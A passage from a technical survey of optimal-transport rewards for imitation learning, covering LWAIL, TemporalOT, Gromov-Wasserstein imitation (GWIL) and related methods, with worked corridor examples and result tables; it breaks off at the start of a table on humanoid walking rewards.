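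The codes come from an intention-conditioned value function (ICVF), which Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine introduced in 2023. It estimates how often an agent that starts in s and heads for a destination z will pass through a third state s₊, with later visits counting for less. The network computes this as a product:

V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

LWAIL keeps only φ(s), the code for the current state. States with the same code have the same predicted future for every destination, so positions on opposite sides of a wall should get different codes.

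Training requires consecutive states but no actions or rewards. For each observed step, the algorithm picks a destination and checks whether the step improved the estimated prospects of reaching it. The loss weights steps that did so nine times as heavily as the others. The network can therefore learn what movement toward a destination would look like from recordings of aimless movement.

LWAIL then freezes φ and trains a critic f on pairs (φ(s), φ(s′)). The slope limit now applies to distances between codes, so f can give very different values to two nearby positions if the learner needs many steps to get from one to the other. The reward is the sigmoid of −f, so it lies between 0 and 1, and TD3 trains the policy.

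The paper also states a theorem that, in nearly deterministic environments, an occupancy over transitions is approximately η·φ(s) for some vector η. The statement requires one η for all transitions, but the η in the proof changes with s and s′. If η can change this way, any number can be written as η·φ(s) as long as φ(s) is not zero. The theorem is also about occupancies, whereas the critic depends on distances between codes. The case for the latent space must therefore come from experiments.

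LWAIL's locomotion tests used one expert trajectory of states, a million online steps and only 10,000 random state pairs for pretraining. Pretraining on a million pairs lowered the average score slightly, from 99 to 96, and taking the pairs from expert behaviour gave 97. It is surprising that so little random data is enough. A body moving at random scores close to zero and rarely comes near a running pose, so the network must extrapolate to most of the expert's states.

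The next table compares the normalised scores of LWAIL and the same method on raw states. In the mazes with shifted starts, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 moved the learner away from the usual starting state.

| Task | LWAIL | Raw states |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 109 | 108 |
| HalfCheetah | 90 | 86 |
| Walker2d | 107 | 62 |
| Ant | 91 | 41 |
| Medium maze | 145 | 118 |
| Medium maze, shifted start | 143 | −17 |
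| Large maze | 157 | 148 |
| Large maze, shifted start | 157 | −11 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 35 | 0 |
| Ball in a cup | 85 | 15 |

The maze results support the argument about walls mainly when the learner started somewhere other than where the expert did. Raw coordinates then failed because the learner first had to find its way to the demonstrated route. They worked fairly well when both started in the same place, probably because demonstrated transitions lay close by along the whole route. These results are encouraging for learners with different dynamics, which will also leave the demonstrated path, but the dynamics in these mazes were unchanged.

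LWAIL's results against other methods are more mixed. It had the best average on the four locomotion tasks, at 99. DIFO, which builds its discriminator from a diffusion model, averaged 93, and PWIL averaged 72. WDAIL, an earlier method with a Wasserstein critic and access to expert actions, averaged 90. But on Ant, LWAIL scored 91, well behind OPOLO's 129 and PWIL's 106. In the Ant maze, SMODICE, which doesn't use transport, scored 44, and WDAIL, which doesn't use a latent space, scored 31.

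Adding the latent space to WDAIL lowered its average score from 90 to 53 and its score on Ant from 88 to 3. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* presents these figures as evidence that the latent space suits its own framework best. The drop also suggests that adding a distance based on reachability may not improve every Wasserstein critic.

### Whose dynamics the distance encodes

Both methods learn their distance from data collected in the learner's environment, so the distance reflects the learner's dynamics. This is the right choice in principle, because if the expert can jump a ditch and the learner cannot, the learned distance between the two banks should be large. PW-DICE also takes the transitions for its flow constraint from the learner's data.

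The ground cost must compare learner states with expert states, but some expert states may never occur in the learner's data. For example, a short-bodied cheetah can reach combinations of height and joint angles that a long-bodied one never reaches. Training g or φ does not determine the codes of such states, so the distances to them could be arbitrary.

Another weakness is that the Euclidean distance between codes is the same in both directions, although getting from one state to another can be much harder than getting back. A walking robot, for example, can fall from an upright pose in a few steps but may be unable to get up again. The full ICVF can represent this difference, but LWAIL keeps only φ and discards the parts needed to do so.

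The R term causes a further problem for PW-DICE. In the corridor, the expert never visits cells 1 and 3, while the learner's recorded data do. A perfect discriminator would make −R infinite there, and the optimal policy would be never to leave cell 0. A trained discriminator gives finite values, but these still add a penalty for states that the learner's dynamics force it to cross. LWAIL has no such term, but like OOPS it matches transitions, which a slower learner cannot reproduce exactly.

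Both papers include tests with experts whose bodies were altered. Yan and colleagues used an Ant with an amputated leg and a cheetah with a short torso, and PW-DICE was generally more robust than SMODICE, LobsDICE and ORIL in their learning curves. With the short-torso expert, LWAIL's lead of about one point over SMODICE is smaller than either method's standard deviation, so the two are indistinguishable. Neither paper includes the same test with a plain distance in place of the learned one, so neither shows whether reachability helps when the dynamics differ.

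LWAIL's noise test also comes close to a change of dynamics. The expert's recording had no noise, while random noise disturbed the learner's actions. The average score fell only from 96 to 92 at a noise level of 0.2, but it fell to 46 at 0.5, where the score on Ant was −13. The paper includes no other method in this test, and strong noise makes running harder whatever the reward.

### Matches far apart in time

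Optimal transport with a distance that respects walls can still ignore the order of the states. Zhu and colleagues describe the usual input to a transport plan as a "bag of states", which records what the learner visited but not when. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, give a minimal example in which the expert visits A, A and B, and the learner visits A, B and A. The transport cost between the two trajectories is zero, but if A is a closed door and B an open one, the expert leaves the door open and the learner shuts it again.

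Their method, TemporalOT, changes the Sinkhorn plan in two ways:

1. The ground cost between a learner frame and an expert frame becomes an average over three consecutive frames from each, which makes it less noisy.
2. A mask allows learner step i to match only expert steps from i − k to i + k. The algorithm sets all other entries of the starting table to zero before it scales the rows and columns.

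The window limits how far apart in time two matched states can be, but states within it can still be matched out of order. In the door example, when the ground cost compares single frames, even k = 1 allows a plan that swaps the last two steps at no cost.

Fu and colleagues tested TemporalOT on nine tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or lifting a basketball above a hoop. The method learned from two video demonstrations without actions, using a fixed image network to compute the features for the ground cost. With k = 10 and episodes of 125 or 175 steps, its average success rate was 61%. The rate was 36% both for an unordered plan with the same discount factor and for a method that adjusts the discount factor as the learner progresses. A discriminator on transitions had a 5% success rate, which Fu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on so few demonstrations. Removing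 either the mask or the averaged cost from TemporalOT lowered performance, and which one mattered more depended on the task.

Dong and colleagues later found a smaller gap on the same nine tasks, with TemporalOT averaging 50%, about six points more than the unordered plan. They also tried segment matching, which needs no transport plan. It divides the demonstration evenly among the learner's steps and scores each step by its distance from the nearest state in its own segment. Here the episodes and demonstrations had equal lengths, so each learner step was compared with the demonstration state at the same step. Segment matching averaged 46%, or 49% after smoothing the rewards over time. Most of TemporalOT's advantage therefore seems to come from respecting time order rather than from the transport plan.

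The same pattern holds on their recorded locomotion data. With IQL, segment matching did as well as training on the true task reward, and TemporalOT came close, while the unordered plan fell short of both. With ReBRAC, a stronger algorithm after tuning, the three methods were nearly equal. Time order became more useful as the number of demonstrations grew from one to 20. Rewards that ignored order got worse, because a state had more chances to resemble an expert state from the wrong stage of the task.

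### When the learner can only move at half speed

TemporalOT and segment matching both assume that the learner moves at about the expert's speed, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. A change of dynamics can easily break this assumption, and a strict window may then penalize the learner for being slow when it cannot move faster.

Suppose an expert carries parts back and forth along a corridor, from cell 0 to cell 8 and back, at two cells per step, so it makes two round trips in 16 steps. The learner can move only one cell per step, so it can make at most one round trip in that time. The table compares a learner that makes the full trip with two that do less of the task. Strict matching compares the learner's state at each step only with the expert's state at the same step. The figures are total distances before dividing by 16.

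| Learner | Unordered plan | Strict matching |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one full round trip | 8 | 44 |
| Walks to cell 4 and waits there | 22 | 30 |
| Never moves | 64 | 64 |

The unordered plan ranks the three learners correctly. Strict matching gives the best score to the learner that waits in the middle and never delivers anything. At step 8, for example, the working learner has just reached cell 8, as it should, but the expert is already back at cell 0, so the learner receives its largest penalty of the episode. The unordered plan ignores speed, which is an advantage here, although it hid the difference between ten slow laps and 100 fast ones.

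A wider window only postpones the problem. At half speed, the learner's step i corresponds to the expert's step i/2, so a window of k = 10 includes that match only for the first 20 steps. Episodes in the robot-arm tests last at least 125 steps. The harm depends on the route. In the earlier one-way corridor, strict matching gives the same totals as PWIL's greedy plan and so ranks the learners correctly. The harm is greatest when the expert turns back or repeats itself, because the lagging learner is then heading in the opposite direction.

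Fu and colleagues tested a difference in speed between expert and learner by dropping frames from the demonstrations. On the basketball task, success fell from 94% at normal speed to 92% at double speed, 77% at triple speed and 44% at quadruple speed. They attribute the decline to the loss of important frames. The small drop at double speed is reassuring, but the arm itself was unchanged and may have kept up by moving faster, which a learner with slow dynamics could not do.

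Another variant uses a window that follows the learner, centred on the most similar expert frame among those up to the current step, so a slow learner can match earlier frames. This did slightly better than the fixed window at normal speed. For a learner at half speed, though, the plan still has to use every expert state. If the learner has only got halfway when the episode ends, the last expert frames may fall outside every learner step's window, and then no valid plan exists.

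Ordered coverage rewards the learner for reaching the expert's states in the right order, regardless of when it reaches them. Huey and colleagues introduced a method called ORCA in 2025, which Dong and colleagues describe as rewarding ordered coverage of the states in a video demonstration whose timing differs from the learner's. A simple version counts how many expert frames the learner has reached so far, where a frame counts only after all earlier ones. In the shuttle example, the full round trip covers eight of the expert's 16 frames, waiting at cell 4 covers three and never moving covers one. The slow learner therefore scores best by making the full round trip, and it can raise that score only by getting further through the task.

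The simple version has its own weakness when the dynamics differ, because a learner whose body can't reach one of the expert's frames gets no credit for matching any later ones. A softer rule could accept near misses, but it would need a distance measure to define "near".

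## The case for Gromov-Wasserstein matching when state spaces differ

Every transport reward so far needs a ground cost between the learner's states and the expert's, but some pairs of bodies have no obvious one. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a pendulum's state has three numbers: the cosine and sine of its angle, and its angular speed. The state of a cartpole, which is a pole hinged to a sliding cart, has five because the cart adds a position and a speed. Subtracting one state from the other is therefore undefined. Padding the shorter list with zeros would allow the subtraction, but the result would depend on the order in which the simulator lists the numbers.

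A researcher can pick shared coordinates by hand, as Liu and colleagues did with the horizontal positions of their Ant and point mass. For the pendulum and the cartpole, the angle of the pole is a natural choice. It is much less clear which joint of a running cheetah corresponds to which joint of a two-legged walker. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) describes the general obstacle, which is that the Wasserstein distance ordinarily requires a function for the cost of moving mass from a point in one space to a point in the other.

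### Comparing distances with distances

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance needs only a distance within each space. The idea resembles lining up two maps that have no place names, using only how far apart the towns are. If the learner's states xᵢ and xₖ correspond to the expert's states yⱼ and yₗ, then the first two should be as far apart as the last two. With d_L for distances between learner states and d_E for distances between expert states, the squared distance is

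GW² = min over θ of Σ |d_L(xᵢ, xₖ) − d_E(yⱼ, yₗ)|² θᵢⱼ θₖₗ

where the sum runs over i, j, k and l. The plan θ obeys the same row and column constraints as before. It appears twice because each term involves two matches.

Suppose the expert visits states 0, 1 and 3 on a line, so the pairwise distances between them are 1, 2 and 3. The table compares four learners.

| Learner's path | Wasserstein distance | GW² |
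|---|---|---|
| Shifted: 10, 11, 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Mirrored: 0, −1, −3 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Run backwards: 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half length: 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.67 | 7/9 |

For the half-length path, the best plan matches first with first, second with second and third with third. The three distances then differ by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and their squares sum to 3.5. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, with a weight of 1/9 each time, so the total is 7/9.

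The first three learners score zero because an isometry, a mapping that keeps all distances unchanged, turns the expert's set of states into theirs. The Wasserstein distance also ignores the order of the states, so only the invariance to position and direction is new. Gromov-Wasserstein still depends on size, so a small robot that performs a perfect miniature of the expert's movement scores worse than a robot of the expert's size that runs the wrong way, which scores zero.

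### From a plan to a reward for each step

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, built an imitation method on this distance, Gromov-Wasserstein Imitation Learning (GWIL). They present it as an extension of PWIL and SIL to agents that live in different spaces. After each episode, GWIL computes a plan between the learner's state-action pairs and those of the expert, and gives step i the reward

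rᵢ = −T Σ |d_L(xᵢ, xₖ) − d_E(yⱼ, yₗ)|² θᵢⱼ θₖₗ

where the sum now runs over j, k and l only, and T is the number of steps. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then improves the policy on these rewards, and the next episode gets a new plan.

On the half-length path, with actions left out, the rewards are −0.83 at 0, −0.42 at 0.5 and −1.08 at 1.5. Their average is −7/9, as it should be. Ordinary optimal transport would give the state at 0 no penalty, since the expert also starts there. Gromov-Wasserstein matching penalizes it because the learner's other states are too close to it. A state's reward therefore depends on the rest of the episode, even when its match does not change.

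Fickinger and colleagues argue that a policy trained on this reward minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. In their proof, they take a policy that maximises the expected reward and note that, under this policy's own occupancy, the expected reward equals −GW². That identity is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because both the plan and the occupancy inside the reward change with the policy. In the example, if the three rewards stayed fixed, the learner would do best to spend the whole episode at 0.5, collecting −0.42 per step instead of −0.78. All the learner's distances would then be zero, and GW² would rise from 7/9 to 28/9.

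GWIL computes a new plan for every episode, so it would detect this mistake afterwards. Total reward correctly ranks episodes by their distance from the demonstration, but the proof does not establish whether the individual rewards show which steps the learning algorithm should change. Similarly, SAIL's critic can score the current policy without necessarily showing how to improve it.

### Two decision processes that are copies of each other

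The theoretical case for GWIL rests on an optimality theorem. It assumes a mapping φ from the expert's states to the learner's and a mapping ψ from the expert's actions to the learner's, both of them isometries. Three more conditions tie the two Markov decision processes together:

- corresponding state-action pairs earn the same task reward;
- corresponding actions lead to corresponding next states with the same probability;
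- corresponding states are equally likely as starting points.

If the expert is optimal, then any learner policy that minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to the expert's policy is isometric to an optimal policy for the learner. Translating the expert's policy through φ and ψ gives an optimal learner policy at distance zero, so the minimum is zero. Any other policy that attains this minimum must have the same internal distances as the translated policy.

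A policy that is isometric to an optimal one need not be optimal, as the mirrored path shows. A preprint of the paper also defined isometric policies by their distances alone. *The Z-Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2024) states that the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between two spaces is zero only when a measure-preserving isometry relates them, so the mapping must also preserve the share of time spent in each state. For example, if two policies move between the same two states, but one splits its time evenly and the other spends nine tenths of its time in the first, they are isometric under the preprint's definition, but the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between them is not zero.

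A more serious problem for a learner with different dynamics is that the conditions make the two processes relabelled copies of each other. The second condition rules out a true dynamics mismatch. A heavier ant or a slower robot does not satisfy it unless some relabelling undoes the difference.

The five-cell corridor shows what can happen when the theorem does not apply. The expert visits cells 0, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the learner moves at most one cell per step. The expert and learner share coordinates, so Gromov-Wasserstein matching is unnecessary here, but the shared coordinates let us compare both distances on the same states.

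| Learner | Path | Wasserstein distance | GW² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the end | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Stops at cell 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Stops at cell 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Never moves | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 4.67 |

The Wasserstein distance ranks the four learners correctly, but the Gromov-Wasserstein distance ranks the one that stops a cell short of the goal first. Shifting a path doesn't change the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, so the expert's path is equivalent to −1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, and the learner that stops at cell 3 differs from this at only two steps, by one cell each. The ranking gets worse in longer episodes, and beyond seven steps even the learner that stops at cell 2 scores better than the one that reaches the goal.

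The theorem leaves the choice of distances open. If each of the learner's cells counts as two units, the learner that stops at cell 2 becomes a perfect copy of the expert. That might be right for a robot half the expert's size and wrong for a slow robot of the same size, so whoever chooses the distances has to know which case applies.

### A maze, a pole and a walker that ran both ways

Fickinger and colleagues tested GWIL on three pairs of domains, using a single expert trajectory and Euclidean distance within each space. In the first, a point mass had to cross a mirror image of the expert's maze. This pair satisfies the theorem's conditions, and GWIL learned to solve the mirrored maze. The test is a fair check that the method works as intended, though the walls and fixed start also left few wrong copies of the expert's behavior that the learner could have settled on.

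In the second pair, the expert was a pendulum and the learner was a cartpole. The theorem does not apply here because there is no isometry between the pendulum's three-coordinate state space and the cartpole's five-coordinate one, in which the cart moves independently. GWIL still learned to swing the pole up.

In the third test, a walker with a 24-dimensional state learned to run from the demonstration of a cheetah with a 17-dimensional state. Depending on the random seed, the walker ran forwards or backwards. Both are good solutions under the objective, but only one does the task. A person watching could immediately pick the right one, so little information is missing for this pair. Still, the demonstration should have supplied that information, and wrong solutions may be harder to spot when the learner's body is less familiar.

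*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* (2023), which introduced a rival image-based method, points out that GWIL's published score of about 600 on cartpole came from a learner that also received the task's own sparse reward. With the imitation reward alone, GWIL did not perform well despite attempts to tune it. A sparse reward would help by signalling success and by distinguishing the right copy from its mirror images. The published score therefore supports using Gromov-Wasserstein matching to guide a learner that already has a task reward, which is a different problem from imitation without one.

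The same paper gives two explanations for the weak result. A single demonstration covers only a fraction of what an optimal policy does, which makes exact recovery harder than the theorem assumes. Using Euclidean distance within each space also restricts the method to rigid transformations. In the cartpole, for instance, the cart's position affects every distance, although nothing in the pendulum corresponds to it. If the cart drifts along its rail, the measured distance from the expert grows, even when the pole is perfectly balanced.

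### Leaving out the expert's actions

GWIL as published compares state-action pairs, so it does not learn from states alone. The actions are easy to drop in principle, because the formula works for any set of points with distances between them. Dropping them would also remove the need for distances between actions to agree across robots. There is little reason for them to agree if one robot takes motor torques as commands and another takes target positions.

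Actions carry information about direction in time. In the theorem, the distance between two state-action pairs is the distance between their states plus the distance between their actions. Suppose an action is the size of the next move. The expert moves +1 from position 0 and then +2 from position 1, so its two pairs are 1 + 1 = 2 apart. A learner that runs the path backwards moves −2 from position 3 and then −1 from position 1, so its pairs are 2 + 1 = 3 apart. Matching on states and actions can therefore distinguish the two paths, while matching on states alone cannot. Neither method can distinguish the mirrored path from the expert's, because its actions are mirrored too.

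Transitions are the usual substitute for actions, but matching them instead of single states still does not distinguish the expert from a learner that visits the same states in reverse. The expert's transitions are (0, 1) and (1, 3), and the backward learner's are (3, 1) and (1, 0). Swapping the two states in every pair turns one set into the other without changing any distance. Adding velocities to the state does not help either, because changing the sign of every velocity is a reflection, which also preserves distances. A state-only version would therefore apply more widely than GWIL but be more ambiguous.

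### Adding something that the two spaces share

The ambiguity disappears only if outside information relates the two spaces, and time order is the easiest such information to obtain. If the plan must match states in order, as in the previous section, the backward path scores 4/9 instead of zero, but the mirrored path still scores zero.

A second option is a fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which adds an ordinary ground cost on whatever features the two spaces have in common:

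(1 − α) × feature cost + α × structure cost

Here the structure cost is the Gromov-Wasserstein sum, and the feature and structure costs use the same transport plan. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) uses such a distance to group 16 robots by body shape. It represents each robot as a graph whose nodes are the torso, joints and feet. The features describe the individual nodes, and the structure cost compares how the nodes connect. This example shows what a shared feature can look like when whole states have nothing in common, although the distance isn't used as an imitation reward.

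In the corridor, with the cell number as the shared feature, the fused distance ranks the full trip above stopping at cell 3 only if the weight α is below 3/7. With a larger α, the learner still stops short. The right value seems hard to find without a task reward.

*Keypoint-Guided Optimal Transport* (2023) starts with a few known pairs of matching points, rules out any transport plan that separates them, and matches the remaining points by their relation to the known ones. The method has a Gromov-Wasserstein form, but its applications are in domain adaptation, cell biology and image translation, not imitation.

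For imitation, the useful keypoints would be fixed landmarks that the learner need not visit. If position 3 in the learner's space is known to match position 3 in the expert's, the expert's states are 3, 2 and 0 away from the landmark, and the mirrored path's states are 3, 4 and 6 away. On a line, one landmark still allows a reflection around it, and a second rules that out. In general, fixing positions in a space with n coordinates takes n + 1 landmarks that do not all lie in one flat slice of it. The walker would need 25, although gravity and the ground already exclude most of the rotations that the distances allow, so fewer might be enough.

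Differences in size need a separate correction. Dividing all distances in each space by the largest in that space gives the half-length path a perfect score, which is appropriate when the learner is a small robot. But it also gives a perfect score to a learner that visits 0, 0.01 and 0.03, and so has hardly moved.

### What it costs to compare pairs

An ordinary transport plan between 1,000 learner states and 1,000 expert states uses a million distances. The Gromov-Wasserstein sum has a trillion terms because it runs over pairs of matches. When the objective uses squared differences, expanding the square turns most of the sum into matrix products, which reduces the work to about two billion multiplications each time the solver updates its plan. GWIL needs a new plan after every episode. *Learn what matters* (Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques, 2022) calls the approach computationally intractable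 for longer demonstrations and reports that it can therefore use only one expert trajectory.

Gromov-Wasserstein matching is also a harder kind of problem. With a fixed ground cost, finding the best transport plan is a linear problem, so a solver can guarantee that its plan is optimal. The Gromov-Wasserstein objective is not convex. For example, suppose the learner and the expert each visit two states that are 1 apart. Both one-to-one matchings have an objective value of 0, but their average, which spreads the mass evenly, has a value of ½.

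Entropic solvers, which Zhu and colleagues discuss in connection with matching across spaces, add the same smoothing term as Sinkhorn imitation. They alternate between two steps:

1. Use the current plan to compute a price for each match, namely how badly it would disagree with all the other matches.
2. Run the Sinkhorn algorithm with these prices as the ground cost, which gives a new plan.

This is much faster than searching over all plans, but the answer depends on the starting point. If the solver starts from the even plan in the two-state example, every match has the same penalty and the Sinkhorn algorithm returns the even plan, so the solver never leaves it. A learner that copies the expert perfectly would then receive a penalty of ½. Real trajectories are rarely exactly symmetric, but two similar episodes can still get quite different plans and rewards.

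Theory for Gromov-Wasserstein solvers usually assumes that they meet the row and column constraints exactly at every step, but in practice they often meet them only approximately. *A Provably Convergent and Practical Algorithm for Gromov--Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (Liang and Yang, 2026) addresses this gap. *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (Houry, Feydy and Vialard, 2026) identifies a broad class of penalties for which the problem reduces to a simpler alignment of points in a larger feature space. Better solvers could make GWIL practical with more and longer demonstrations, but they would not determine which way the walker runs, since both directions are equally good even at the exact optimum.

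### Gromov-Wasserstein matching in robotics since GWIL

Recent robotics research mostly uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance for purposes other than scoring a learner's steps. Of these, the closest to imitation is preference transfer. *PEARL* (2023) takes people's preferences between trajectories on one task and aims to reuse them on a second task without asking again. It matches trajectories across the two tasks with a Gromov-Wasserstein plan and uses that plan to transfer the preference labels. The robot then learns a reward from the transferred labels. The two tasks may differ in their states and dynamics but must share their actions.

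*PrefO2O* (2026) drops that last restriction and also transfers preferences between different bodies. PEARL aligns raw states and actions, whereas PrefO2O first learns a representation of preferences meant to be the same across tasks, then computes the Gromov-Wasserstein plan in that representation. PW-DICE and LWAIL similarly replace straight-line distance with a learned one. This makes sense in both cases because a plan that relies entirely on distances within each space can be no better than those distances. Preference labels also show which of two behaviours is worse, information that state recordings lack.

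*TERRA* (2026) uses the distance to measure how well any mapping between two domains could possibly work. Its distance within a domain compares consequences instead of coordinates: two state-action pairs are close if they lead to similar next states and earn similar rewards. Suppose a mapping carries one domain's occupancy onto the other's and never misstates a transition or a reward by more than ε. Every distance then changes by at most 2ε, so

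GW ≤ 2ε

and no such mapping can have an error below half the Gromov-Wasserstein distance (here with plain differences instead of squares). The bound holds under further assumptions about how the domains' representations line up. It is a natural complement to GWIL's theorem, which covers only the case where the error is zero. For state-only imitation it has the drawback of needing actions and rewards from both sides, and a lower bound cannot show that a good mapping exists.

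Two other papers are less closely related to the problem. *UniOMA* (2026) aligns data from a robot's different sensors, for which a direct cost function is equally hard to define. *LAST* (2026) uses the Gromov-Wasserstein view to design the units in which a robot model represents actions, but does not optimise the distance. None of this 2026 work trains an imitator on a Gromov-Wasserstein reward, so GWIL's experiments and later comparisons with it remain the main evidence.

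### Learning the mapping instead

The main alternative is to learn a mapping between the two state spaces and then imitate as usual. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* that imitation between different bodies depends on correspondences that preserve structure. Researchers usually learn these correspondences from proxy tasks, which are simpler tasks that both bodies have already performed. Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021) learn them from states alone in *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*. Their proxy trajectories don't need to be paired or aligned in time, and in one example the expert is an Ant and the learner is a HalfCheetah.

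Proxy tasks can rule out mappings that GWIL alone cannot. If both bodies have been recorded walking forwards, for example, a mapping that sends forwards to backwards no longer fits. This approach requires extra data and a judgement that the proxy tasks resemble the real one closely enough.

Franzmeyer and colleagues try to learn the mapping without proxy tasks or expert actions. Their method, UDIL, first selects the expert coordinates that best distinguish real transitions from randomly paired states. For three simulated runners, these were the position and height of the torso. UDIL then jointly trains the policy and a mapping from the learner's states to these coordinates, aiming to fool a discriminator that tries to tell the learner's transitions from the expert's. Hopper and Walker travelled about half as far as when trained on their true rewards, and HalfCheetah travelled about 13% of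 the expert's distance.

UDIL consistently beat GWIL in these tests, including when both had a single demonstration. Franzmeyer and colleagues found GWIL's results "highly stochastic" and attribute this to the Gromov-Wasserstein distance itself. They scored learners by how far they travelled in the intended direction, so a GWIL learner that ran well but backwards counted as a failure. That is the right way to score the task, but it doesn't show how much of GWIL's deficit came from choosing the wrong direction and how much from not learning to run.

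The choice of coordinates visibly changed how UDIL's agents moved. With only three coordinates, Hopper and HalfCheetah lay down and pushed themselves along the floor. With more, their movements looked more like the demonstration, but they generally covered less ground. Franzmeyer and colleagues ask whether a humanoid imitating a cheetah should crawl like one or walk in the same direction, and conclude that the problem has no unique answer unless someone specifies which is wanted. In GWIL, the choice is fixed by default because its distances include every coordinate. UDIL still leaves some ambiguity because its mapping can include a reflection.

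*Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) resolves it with at least one expert demonstration in the learner's own body. Its method, AdaptDICE, also uses recorded actions. It learns to map the learner's states and actions to the expert's so that a value function trained on the expert's side stays consistent along the learner's recorded transitions. It then clones the learner's recorded actions, weighting them by a mixture of the expert's evidence and the learner's own. The last column of the table omits the foreign expert.

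| Task | GWIL | AdaptDICE | AdaptDICE, learner's data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.8 | 2,290 | 2,534 |
| Ant | −2,892 | 3,673 | 3,922 |
| HalfCheetah | −801 | 4,171 | −2.3 |
| Block lifting | 0.0 | 38.5 | 11.9 |
| Door opening | 34.5 | 139.5 | 58.1 |
| Table wiping | 0.0 | 19.7 | 13.9 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that GWIL "can barely make any learning progress", and suspect that its ambiguity is the cause. But their comparison puts GWIL at a disadvantage. They replaced the fresh episodes it relies on with recorded data and gave it one trajectory from the foreign expert, while AdaptDICE had 400 expert trajectories and 2,000 mixed ones from the expert's domain. A score near zero on Hopper also looks more like a policy that has not learned to move than one that runs the wrong way.

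As the last column shows, AdaptDICE's average on Hopper and Ant was slightly higher when it ignored the foreign expert. The foreign data helped most clearly on block lifting, door opening and HalfCheetah, although HalfCheetah scores varied widely between seeds. A demonstration in the learner's own body resolves the ambiguity about direction, but on some tasks the foreign expert then adds little.

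## Are transport rewards smoother than discriminator rewards?

Advocates of optimal transport often call its rewards smooth, but the word can refer to four different properties:

- the reward still guides the learner when none of its states overlap with the expert's;
- a small change of state changes the reward only a little;
- the reward for a given state stays much the same throughout training;
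- the reward depends little on which states happen to be in the sample.

A method can have one of these properties without the others. Nearly all the evidence comes from learners with the same body and physics as the expert.

### When the states do not overlap

Suppose the expert is always at one point and the learner is always at another, x metres away. The only transport plan moves all the mass x metres, so the Wasserstein distance is x. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two. The mixture gives each point a probability of ½, so

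JS = ½ log(1 / ½) + ½ log(1 / ½) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

for every x above zero. A learner that moves from 10 metres away to 1 metre away cuts the Wasserstein distance by 90% and leaves the Jensen-Shannon divergence unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues think this does the most harm early in training, when the learner often visits states that the expert never did. Chang and colleagues add that state-only learners cannot shorten this stage by first cloning the expert's actions. If the dynamics differ, the stage can be permanent, because the learner may never be able to reach some of the expert's states.

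The argument originated with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator. The generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output, so it can't learn where that output is flat. Most imitation methods use only the reward's values at states the learner has visited, so the problem for them is a discriminator that gives all of those states the same reward.

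A trained discriminator need not behave like the ideal one, ρₑ / (ρₑ + ρ). The ideal discriminator is undefined at states that neither the expert nor the learner visits, so in practice the neural network determines the reward there. A regulariser, which restricts how the network can fit the data, can make that reward useful.

The discriminator's output before its conversion to a probability is h = log D − log(1 − D). If the regulariser keeps the slope of h at one or less, and the expert and learner are x metres apart, the best h is x/2 at the expert, −x/2 at the learner and linear in between. Used as a reward, h rises by one for every metre the learner moves toward the expert, just as an optimal Wasserstein critic does.

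The choice of reward formula still matters. With the same discriminator, GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) rises from 0.13 to 0.31 when a learner 4 metres away moves one metre closer. For a learner 20 metres away, the same move raises the reward only from 0.00005 to 0.0001.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that spectral normalisation, which limits the slope of each layer of a network, was the best discriminator regulariser overall. Without explicit regularisation, discriminators did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the reinforcement-learning algorithm's. The study suggests that slow training also regularises the discriminator.

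Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, reach a similar conclusion about GANs. They trained generators to reproduce eight clusters of points in a plane. Limiting the discriminator's slope improved both an ordinary GAN and a Wasserstein GAN, although the limit has no theoretical role in the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The slope limit may therefore explain some of the success credited to Wasserstein methods.

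A bounded penalty may even help. GAIL's reward did better than h in two tasks with human demonstrations, door opening and hammering, although h did better with demonstrations from trained agents. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* suggests this is because the human recordings varied in length while the learner's episodes did not, so an exact match may have been impossible. The Jensen-Shannon divergence limits the penalty for such a mismatch, whereas the divergence that corresponds to h can be infinite. A Wasserstein penalty is between the two because it is finite but grows with distance.

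Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the non-overlap argument directly in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk using recorded motion. In one condition, episodes began in states from the demonstration. In the other, the robot began standing still in a default pose, far from anything in the recording. Every method used the same policy network and was trained with PPO for 50 million steps.

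The discriminator comes from Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a widely used method for learning natural movement. One transport reward scores the robot by its distance from an average of the matched expert frames. Another uses a debiased Sinkhorn score directly. Zou and colleagues' own method, FMP, fits a network to that score and also trains it at points along paths from the robot's motion to the expert's. The table shows forward speed in metres per second late in the episode.

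| Reward | Start in a demonstrated state | Start in the default pose |
|---|---|---|
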